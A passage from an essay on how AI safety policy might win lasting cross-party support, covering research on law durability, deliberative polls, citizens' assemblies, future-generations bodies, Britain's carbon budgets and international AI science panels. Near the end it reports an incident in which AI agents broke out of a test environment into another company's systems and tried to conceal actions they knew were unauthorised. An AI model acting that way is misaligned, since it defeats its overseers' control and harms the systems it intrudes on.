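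A count that includes failures is more useful. Between 1985 and 2016, majority parties in Congress set 254 legislative priorities and got nothing on 49% of them. In only ten cases (4%), they got most of what they wanted despite the other party's opposition. The count ends before the party-line laws of 2017, 2022 and 2025, but those all passed through budget reconciliation, which a safety-testing law probably couldn't use.

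### Does attention help a bill?

In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Slow Boring, 2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argue that a divided Congress can still pass laws on some subjects because few people are watching. When nobody regards a bill as a victory for the president, members of the other party can vote for it without angering their own supporters.

Slow Boring's examples of laws passed with little publicity include a rewrite of federal school policy, a $305 billion transport law and a Trump-era energy law that provided $35 billion for clean energy research and cut a powerful class of greenhouse gases. The energy law helped the climate considerably but wasn't presented as a climate bill. Slow Boring advises campaigners to brief congressional staff and help interested members draft bills, rather than run hashtag campaigns or build mass movements. On this view, Lovely's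 plan to make AI more prominent would make a deal harder to reach.

Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that cause and effect may run the other way. A bill may attract little attention because few people disagree with it, in which case it would have passed anyway. The 2021 infrastructure law received heavy coverage and still won votes from both parties in the Senate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare equally controversial bills that differed only in how much attention they got, and a list of quiet successes doesn't provide that comparison.

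Another difficulty with AI is that quiet negotiations favour whoever has the most lobbyists, as Mancur Olson's reasoning implies. Public attention helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, though it hasn't produced a federal safety law.

The two strategies may suit different jobs. Public attention seems to be good at stopping unpopular measures, and quiet work at passing technical ones that no powerful industry opposes. Money for testing laboratories might pass quietly, but a law that lets the government suspend an AI model almost certainly won't.

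### Do laws passed by one party last?

Campaigners often assume that a law with votes from both parties will last longer. The research is less tidy than that.

Outright repeal is rare. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, explains that repealing a law is harder than passing one. Supporters of a new law can trade favours and adjust its terms until they have a majority, but legislators have little to bargain over in a repeal. Some people also depend on the law by the time its opponents try to repeal it. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law, passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote and survived the Republicans' attempt to repeal it in 2017. Repeals are most likely in a law's first ten years, and most likely to succeed when a united party has just returned to power after a long absence.

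After the 2024 election, Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving, but Congress ended many of its subsidies the following July. His research is about formal repeals, and he had warned that Congress can undo a law in other ways.

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) reject the idea that federal programmes are practically immortal. They studied all 2,059 programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress cut, altered or ended them at a higher rate when control passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. This supports the worry about laws passed by one party, though it doesn't show that programmes with votes from both parties fared any better.

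Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws passed by diverse coalitions than those passed by strong, united ones. They argue that a united majority can write a law to protect it from later changes. This seems to weaken the case for bipartisanship, but they judged coalitions by whether different parties held the presidency and Congress and by how far the House and Senate disagreed, not by counting each party's votes. An amendment can also strengthen a law.

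In *The roots of legislative durability* (2016), Michelle Whyman traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012. She found that the most durable had gone through long deliberation, usually in several committees, and had not come to a vote in the last moments of a session. She also credits genuine compromise. Her findings and Maltzman and Shipan's may both be right, because long deliberation doesn't require two parties, and a deal between two parties can still be rushed through on the last night. A campaigner who wants a law to last should therefore care about the hearings as well as the final vote.

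*How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, provides the most striking evidence that laws persist. It examines more than 800 proposals put to referendums in American states after 1900 and decided by 2.5 percentage points or less. Luck largely determined which side won these close votes. A century later, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Left-wing and right-wing policies lasted about equally well.

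His explanation is that people stop thinking about a subject once the vote is over, so nobody bothers to reverse the result. Policies that had more news coverage before the election cycle, or that were likely to attract more interest afterwards, did not last as well. This is discouraging for AI safety laws, because AI is unlikely to drop out of the news. Whichever party passed it, an AI safety law would also lack some of the protection Ragusa describes, because few people would notice losing its benefits.

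### How much time is there?

Until Trump leaves office, both camps need Republican votes. To win them, Heninger would persuade Republicans through people they trust, while Lovely would make inaction embarrassing for Trump.

Whether campaigners should side with one party depends partly on when the danger comes. Suppose Democrats win the presidency, get around the Senate's 60-vote rule and pass a safety law alone at the start of 2029, and Republicans repeal it four years later. Suppose also that a law both parties accept would take until the start of 2032 but would never be repealed. If the danger is spread evenly over the 20 years from 2027 to 2046, the Democrats' law covers four of those years and the joint law covers 15. If it all comes before 2033, the Democrats' law still covers four years and the joint law covers only one.

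Someone who expects the critical period within a few years should therefore care much less about whether a law lasts than someone who expects decades of risk. This may explain some of the disagreement between campaigners who otherwise want the same rules. The example oversimplifies the choice, because a party-line law could make the other party less willing to agree to any later deal, and waiting for a deal may produce nothing.

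### Unexpected allies

*Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a paper by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas for a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society, suggests ways to keep a dispute from dividing people into two camps. It is about researchers rather than political parties. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and researchers who studied present harms such as discrimination complained that it drew attention to speculative dangers. Each side has since accused the other of bad faith.

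According to the paper, the split is largely false, because both sides want regulation and neither trusts companies to police themselves. It recommends giving different concerns to different departments of one institution, working on joint projects, and testing disputed claims, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did in their experiments with headlines about extinction.

Another recommendation is to be a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly that the other side is right about something. The paper doesn't test this, but there is some support for it from nuclear arms control, where senators took an endorsement more seriously when it came from a hawk. The right-wingers who agreed with Sanders about cameras did the same thing. An unexpected messenger can still lose, as Doug Fiefia did when the White House opposed his AI bill in Utah.

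Making peace between AI safety and AI ethics researchers could also make it harder to win over Republicans. Many Americans associate work on algorithmic discrimination with the left, and Idaho's Republican legislature passed its law on court software after the sponsor dropped a requirement about bias. Some campaigners would therefore rather stay neutral towards the AI ethics movement. That might help in a conservative state legislature, but it would lose the support of people who already want AI companies regulated.

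The paper's last suggestion is to give the public a direct say. In a longer version, Bristow and colleagues (2023) point to the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs "alignment assemblies" to gather public views on AI, and to OpenAI-funded experiments in democratic input. Such exercises don't depend on either party's leaders, but a company can still ignore the advice it gets.

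## Does structured deliberation among citizens reduce division?

One proposed remedy for division is to bring supporters of opposing parties together to hear the same arguments, which they seldom do otherwise. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, has organised such meetings since the 1990s and calls them deliberative polls. In the best-known American one, Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the questions that divided them, but ten months later they had largely gone back to their old views.

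### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. A polling organisation recruits a random sample of the public and asks for their opinions before they have seen any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views checks it for balance.
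3. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups. Each has a moderator whose training includes hiding their own opinions.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants privately answer the original questionnaire again. A control group answers it at about the same times but gets no briefing and attends no meetings.

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both choose their members by lot. Participants in a poll do not have to agree or vote in front of the group, but an assembly has to produce a joint recommendation. The assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, for example, had about 160 members who met over successive weekends. A government can act on a recommendation more easily than on a set of questionnaires, but assembly members may go along with the majority to reach an agreement.

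Discussion may well make division worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to fit in. Deliberative polls try to prevent this with mixed groups, balanced material and secret answers. They also rely on an old psychological finding that hostile groups come to like each other better when they meet as equals and work on a common task.

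The discussion seems to matter more than the briefing. When researchers separated the two in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the briefing hardly changed their opinions.

### "America in One Room"

In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. The research organisation NORC recruited them and a control group of 844 from its national panel. The Helena Group Foundation paid for the research.

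Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised. On each of the 26, most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion were on opposite sides, and at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale while at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other. The table shows the average distance between the two parties' mean ratings.

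| Subject | Polarised proposals | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

*Average gap in points on the 0–10 scale, calculated from the published party means.*

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the change was significant compared with the control group on 20 of them. Still, about three-quarters of the average gap remained after the weekend.

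Some of the individual changes were large. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%, and support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Republican opposition to rejoining the Iran nuclear deal fell from 63% to 41%, which suggests that voters' opposition to a deal with an adversary can soften.

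Opinions moved least on the environment, the subject closest to long-term technological risk. Republican opposition to the Paris climate agreement fell from 56% to 40%, but the parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure.

In Persuasion's essay *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the organisers write that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation. That is true of the participants who began at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, but not of party members as a whole. Participants who began at the ends could only move towards the middle, though they did move significantly more than their counterparts in the control group.

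The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarised. Deliberation may likewise have little division to remove on AI, where most Democrats and most Republicans still take the same side on most questions.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. These are large effects for an experiment of this kind, although both parties' average ratings of each other remained unfavourable.

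### What remained a year later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.0 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.3 to 4.8 and then returned to 4.3. Compared with the control group, the participants showed no clear lasting change in their policy views. Their feelings about the other party reverted similarly.

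The participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign, which restored the elite cues that voters normally rely on. The briefing in Dallas had removed those cues by leaving out which party or candidate supported each proposal. Dan Kahan's theory that people believe what keeps them in good standing with their group would predict the same reversal. A Republican's companions in Dallas included Democrats who listened politely, but at home he was mostly among people whose good opinion he needed.

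Fishkin and colleagues did find a difference in voting intentions. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. The researchers believe the weekend made people more interested in politics, and participants were indeed more likely to follow the campaign and to think their opinions were worth hearing.

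I would be wary of a 15-point difference in Biden's support a year after one weekend.

The participants started out better educated than the control group and slightly further left. The researchers adjusted for those differences, but in their analysis the change in policy views over the weekend accounts for only about a two-point rise in the chance of voting for Biden. Something they didn't measure may explain much of the rest.

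### The climate edition

In 2021 the organisers repeated the exercise online, covering only climate and energy. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report on 962 participants in 104 video groups and a control group of 661. Software moderated the discussions by limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting quiet members to speak and intervening when anyone was abusive.

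Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, while most Republicans remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. In Dallas, opinions had moved less on the environment than on any other topic, so spending more time on a single subject may help, although the questions also differed.

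A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, participants' views on the importance of climate change predicted their choice of party much better than the control group's did. Those who called it the most important issue were about 10% more likely than similar people in the control group to want a Democratic Congress, and those who thought it unimportant were 23% less likely to. This suggests that deliberation can make an issue matter to voters when it usually doesn't. But it also tied the issue more closely to party choice, which would be a drawback for campaigners who want to keep AI safety out of party politics.

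### What people have tried on AI

Deliberation on AI has mostly dealt with how people use it rather than with catastrophic risk. In October 2023, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford held an online forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country thought AI had a positive effect and found it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans if users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Meta, which makes chatbots, helped choose the subject. In early 2024 Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

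French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and the company Demoscan, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The assembly's 40 members produced 20 proposals. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), also drew on a survey of 734 residents.

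None of these three events was designed to test whether supporters of opposing parties would move closer on AI. The nearest American evidence comes from surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024), which calls its method a "policymaking simulation". Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, judge strongly worded arguments for and against it, and then decide as if they were making the policy.

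In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, 79% of respondents supported government certification of AI. The university announced that majorities in both parties backed all five domestic proposals, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents also worried about China overtaking the United States, but they worried more about the government waiting until AI had done harm, according to RCR Wireless' *University of Maryland survey found that support for AI regulation crosses party*.

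In the survey, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats also said the United States should work for an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Republican support is surprising because most Republicans in the Fox News poll wanted the country to regulate AI independently. Republicans may make an exception for these weapons, or they may find a specific treaty more appealing than "coordination" in general.

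The simulation is a tougher test than an ordinary poll because respondents read the case against each proposal. But they decide only after reading the arguments, so the results can't show how many changed their minds. They also read alone and never meet anyone from the other party. The surveys show that support for regulation withstands written counter-arguments, but if discussion is what changes opinions, as the earlier deliberative polls suggest, that support might still weaken when people argue with each other.

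### Who comes, and who writes the briefing?

Organisers can invite people at random, but few will give up a weekend to discuss tax policy with strangers, and those who do may be unusually open to persuasion. In Dallas, the participants and the control group initially gave nearly identical answers when asked whether people who disagreed with them had good reasons. This is reassuring, though members of the control group had also agreed to answer long questionnaires, so they may not have been typical either.

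The Maryland survey required much less effort from participants but had a weaker sample. Its 1,202 respondents came from panels that people join voluntarily, and the response rate was 7.9%, according to the Program for Public Consultation (2025). Weighting can correct for differences in age, education and party, but not for how much people like giving opinions.

The people who write the briefing have a good deal of influence. In Dallas, opinion moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which is hard to explain by a briefing that favoured one party throughout. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. In the climate edition, opinion moved in one direction on almost everything, which could mean that the material was slanted or that people want more done about climate change when they learn more about it.

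A briefing on AI catastrophe would be harder to write than one on climate change, because there is no comparable expert consensus. The worried and sceptical forecasters described earlier were still far apart after weeks of debate. A briefing that gives both sides equal space will look alarmist to the sceptics and complacent to the worried. Organisers could let each side write its own case and publish all the material, so that outsiders can at least check what participants read.

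### Can a few hundred people change a nation?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if deliberation changes the participants' minds, most of the people they are supposed to represent will disagree with them. Fishkin and colleagues answer that the results show what the public would think under good conditions. On this view, it matters little if opinions later revert, because the purpose was to give advice while the arguments were fresh. This is a fair defence of deliberation as a way to advise governments, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that a weekend's discussion cures division.

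Their other answer is to involve far more people. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national "Deliberation Day" before elections, and automated moderation makes something like it cheaper. But involving just one per cent of American adults, about 2.7 million people, would still take 270,000 groups of ten, compared with 104 groups in the climate edition. If all these people's views shifted as far as those of the participants in Dallas and never shifted back, the average gap between the parties nationally would shrink by about a hundredth of a point.

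### Why governments listened in Ireland and less in France

A small assembly can have a large effect if a government acts on its advice. Ireland is the usual example. Its Convention on the Constitution, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman, recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended allowing abortion, an issue Irish politicians had avoided for decades. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposal, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%.

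Both questions were narrow enough for a referendum, and party leaders wanted someone else to take the lead. Public opinion had also been growing more liberal for years, so the assemblies may have done more to give politicians the confidence to act than to change voters' minds.

Irish governments have not acted on other recommendations. The convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government promised a referendum but never held it. In the assembly's work on climate change, 89% of members supported a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, but the government did not adopt it. This is consistent with Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, since the cost would have fallen on a well-organised industry. In 2024 voters also heavily rejected two constitutional changes that followed an assembly on gender equality, although the government had altered the wording.

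In France, President Emmanuel Macron set up a citizens' convention on climate after protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends, and his government weakened others. For instance, the members wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

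The French members had a much harder task than the Irish ones. They had to propose a whole programme, many parts of which would cost some industry money, and they were backed only by a promise from the president that ministers and legislators had never agreed to be bound by. An assembly on AI safety would probably resemble the French convention more than the Irish debate on marriage, because developers would bear much of the cost and have many lobbyists. Its organisers could improve its chances by asking one question that a legislature can answer with a vote, and by getting party leaders to promise, before the result is known, that they will respond to it publicly.

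Ireland may provide a test of whether deliberation reduces division over AI. A parliamentary committee there included a citizens' assembly on AI among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report (SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*) and repeated the call in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, a report from a meeting of experts and organisations calls for a permanent assembly (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). An Irish assembly could usefully advise on AI in schools and hospitals, which the Irish government runs. But slowing the development of the most powerful models would require the agreement of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

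## Which institutions could keep a long-term policy alive across changes of government?

A citizens' assembly disbands after a few weekends, and the next government has no obligation to its members. The dangers of nuclear weapons and advanced AI will probably outlast many governments, so some reformers want permanent bodies, binding targets or new election rules to keep policies in place. Countries have already tried most of these ideas, often for long enough to see what happened when the government changed.

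### Someone to speak for future people

Future people can't vote, but a government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales did in its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. Welsh public bodies must set long-term goals and explain how they will meet them, and a Future Generations Commissioner checks their work. The commissioner can't stop a project but can recommend changes, which a public body must make unless it has a good reason not to.

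The commissioner's best-known success was the rejection of a motorway around Newport. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, turned down the relief road, which would have cost more than £1 billion, in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had campaigned against the road. But Drakeford said it was too expensive and that he would have refused it on environmental grounds anyway, so nobody can tell how much difference she made. Labour also led the Welsh government throughout the Act's first decade, so no new ruling party had a chance to repeal it during that time.

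Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 as a temporary body and made it permanent in 2000. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee's 17 members, legislators from several parties, write a reply. The committee has outlasted prime ministers from three parties, but it rarely handles bills, so a government loses little by keeping it.

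Israel and Hungary went further, but neither country's office lasted in its original form. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations. He could demand information from ministries and, in practice, delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament named no successor. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008. In 2012, under a new constitution written by Viktor Orbán's party, a general ombudsman's office absorbed the post and a deputy took over the work.

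In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill conclude from these two cases that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still "too partisan to survive an election cycle". They would start with weaker bodies, which a new government has less reason to abolish.

Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and these don't fit it well. Neither office could veto a law, and Hungary merged all its specialised ombudsmen at the same time, so Orbán's party may not have been targeting this one in particular. The US Office of Technology Assessment, one of the weak bodies that John and MacAskill admire, was also shut down. It wrote 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. It had no power over anybody, and Democrats and Republicans had equal numbers of seats on its board. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. Republicans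 took over Congress in January 1995 and closed the office that September by cutting off its funding, without repealing the law that had created it.

Their other example, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, has never faced this test, because one party has governed Singapore since 1959.

### Four proposals from two philosophers

John and MacAskill's first proposal is to create government research institutes that choose their own topics. Professional associations would pick the researchers so that politicians couldn't, and the legislature might have to read the reports and respond. Such a requirement would have helped the Office of Technology Assessment get its reports considered, but it wouldn't have funded the office.

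John and MacAskill also want a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot for about two years and paid roughly what legislators earn. The assembly would give non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. They expect it to reduce polarisation, but in Fishkin's experiments that effect had largely disappeared within a year. A standing assembly might keep its own members less polarised for longer but have little effect on other voters.

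The third idea is the posterity impact statement, modelled on the environmental assessments that many countries require before major building work. Anyone who proposed a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish an estimate of those effects. The penalty for a harmful proposal could be only embarrassment, or legislators could be required to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A bill introduced in Britain's House of Lords in 2020 would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, but it never became law.

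It is hard to see how anyone would fill in such a form for an AI law, because forecasters who studied the danger for weeks ended up more than a hundredfold apart on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Each party could find an expert to support its own number. Opponents of wind farms and power lines have also learned to use environmental assessments to delay projects that would help the climate.

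The last proposal, which the two philosophers call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts. They would work towards measurable long-term targets, and their pensions would depend on the results decades later. In one version, the members serving then would set their predecessors' pensions, knowing that their own successors would do the same for them.

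Both houses would have to pass every law, so the new house would add a veto point. If the earlier example had a fifth stage, also with a 70% chance of success, a bill's chance of becoming law would fall from 24% to 17%. A house for the future would presumably pass more than 70% of safety bills. But it would also make every existing law harder to repeal, including bad ones, and whoever wrote its targets would have a great deal of power over people who had never voted for them.

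### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act is the best-known attempt to hold later governments to a distant goal. It passed its final House of Commons vote in 2008 by 463 to 3. The Act requires the government to set five-year limits on emissions, called "carbon budgets", about twelve years before each period starts. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends each limit and reports every year on progress. Ministers may reject the committee's advice but must explain why, and both houses of Parliament must approve each budget.

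A politician risks almost nothing today by making a promise about 2050. The carbon budgets break that promise into nearer limits, and the yearly reports give journalists and the opposition something to quote when ministers fall behind. Judges can also intervene, as the High Court did in 2022 and 2024 when it ruled that a Conservative government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful. Labour's current plan, published in October 2025, contains policies for the budgets up to 2037, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2026).

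Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 survived changes of ruling party in 2010 and 2024. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. Britain stayed within its first three carbon budgets, which ran to 2022, and its emissions are now about half what they were in 1990. This was not all due to the Act, because the recession after 2008 made the first budget easy to meet, and emissions had been falling since the 1990s as power stations switched from coal to gas.

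Cross-party support ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She still said that "climate change is real", as Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean* reports, but offered nothing to replace the law. Her party argued that repeal would let it put growth and cheaper energy first. Murray's *'A terrible decision for business'* reports that business groups reacted angrily and warned that repeal would undermine investment. Companies that depend on a law can make it harder to repeal, but their objections did not stop Badenoch from promising to repeal this one.

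In June 2026, the Commons voted 329 to 93 to approve the seventh carbon budget, which limits emissions between 2038 and 2042 to about 87% below their level in the early 1990s. The parties were far more divided than in 2008. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), every Labour and Liberal Democrat MP who voted was in favour, and every Conservative and Reform UK MP who voted was against.

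British voters will elect at least two more Parliaments before that budget takes effect, and any of them could scrap it. No Parliament can bind the next, so a majority of one is enough. A backbencher has already introduced a short repeal bill, the UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026). Such bills seldom pass without government support, but a government that wanted repeal could pass much the same text. The Act could make backsliding embarrassing only while the main parties agreed that governments should keep to it.

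Its supporters may also have relied too much on that agreement. ECIU's *Analysis* points out that a small committee of MPs dealt with the sixth carbon budget in 2021 and the full House never debated it. For the seventh, ministers conceded a half-day debate, which Cooper (2026) describes in *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* as a real say for MPs. Half a day isn't long for a decision about how a country will heat its homes and travel in 2040. People who never heard the case for a target may see less reason to defend it when it starts to cost them money.

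An AI version would be hard to write. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that global warming can be measured objectively but AI capabilities and risks cannot, and that any specific limit on AI would be arbitrary. The nearest thing to a tonne of carbon is the amount of computing used to train a model. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing, so a limit set twelve years ahead would probably be useless long before it applied. A legislature could still copy the adviser, the yearly report and the duty to reply without setting numerical limits.

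### The same facts for every government

Scientific panels are meant to give successive governments a common starting point. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose its questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A minister can't easily disown a summary that her own officials have approved. The process is slow, and each cycle takes six or seven years. Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has also become harder as climate change has become more political.

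AI has two newer counterparts. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

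| Date | Body | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | First full report |
| 15 October 2025 | International AI Safety Report | First short update, on capabilities and risks |
| 25 November 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Second short update, on technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Second full report |
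| 1 July 2026 | UN panel | Preliminary report, covering seven areas from AI science to child safety |
| 21 September 2026 | UN panel | First thematic report, on AI agents and loss of control |

*The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.*

Unlike the IPCC, neither body asks governments to approve its text, which saves years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. One report a year still proved too slow, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they started the short updates for that reason.

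The disadvantage is that governments can ignore what they have not approved. The United States declined to back the second safety report. It also voted against the UN panel, as did Paraguay, but the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

According to Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, those countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the UN's AI panel and a larger part in nominating its experts, while rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Governments couldn't agree on the panel's working rules, so the founding resolution left them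 vague.

The panel has at least been quick. Its September report covered an incident from the same summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports that the agents identified their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning and tried to conceal them. The panel added that the eventual end of the attack did not prove that people can reliably control such agents (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). The IPCC could not have published on an event within a few months. But the panel's thematic reports go through less scientific checking than its annual ones, so a mistake in one of them could hurt the panel's reputation early on.

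### Do agreed facts end arguments?

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the panel at its first meeting that it would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts" and then to workable solutions (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). It is doubtful, however, that shared facts will lead to workable solutions.

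The IPCC completed six rounds of assessment between 1990 and 2023. Over much of that time, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on global warming more than tripled. The reports didn't close the gap, though they may have kept it from growing wider, and many Republicans never saw or trusted them. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested the effect of scientific agreement more directly in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They told some of their more than 10,000 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants estimated the consensus more accurately and became slightly more worried, but no more supportive of public action.

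Badenoch's position fits this result. She accepts the science but objects to the cost, and she won't learn from a seventh IPCC assessment how much a British household should pay to reduce warming that will mostly harm other people.

People disagree about what matters in AI as well as about the facts. Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies spoke at a UN Security Council briefing on the dangers of AI in September 2026. A former OECD official complained in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that the briefing had left out jobs, inequality and the labour market, which the official thinks can be just as serious as losing control of AI agents. Someone could accept everything in the panel's report on those agents and still hold this view. Donald Trump objected to who would be in charge. He told the General Assembly that month that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist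 scheme" to control AI, according to Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

Shared facts still make literal denial harder, and politicians who agree about a danger can at least bargain over who pays. They help most where each side would want the same thing if it had the same information, as with a fault that could hurt everyone's systems. The panel warned in July that evidence on AI may become clear only when it is too late to act (United Nations, 2026). If so, governments will have to decide while the facts are still in dispute.

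### Getting both parties into the room

A president usually shows the Senate a treaty after signing it, when senators can do little except vote yes or no. Three treaties from the 1970s were still waiting for approval in 1985, when the Senate's leaders, the Republican Bob Dole and the Democrat Robert Byrd, set up an Arms Control Observer Group to involve senators earlier. Senators from both parties travelled to Geneva and heard from the American negotiators while the talks were under way. A senator could raise an objection while there was time to address it, and could later vouch for the treaty to colleagues who had not followed the details.

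The Senate easily approved the INF and START I treaties, but Republican presidents had signed both, so the observers may have made little difference. In 1999 the Senate gave the group a wider remit and a new name, and later that year rejected the test ban. The renamed group also received briefings on New START, which most Republicans then opposed, so senators' familiarity with a treaty evidently doesn't ensure their support.

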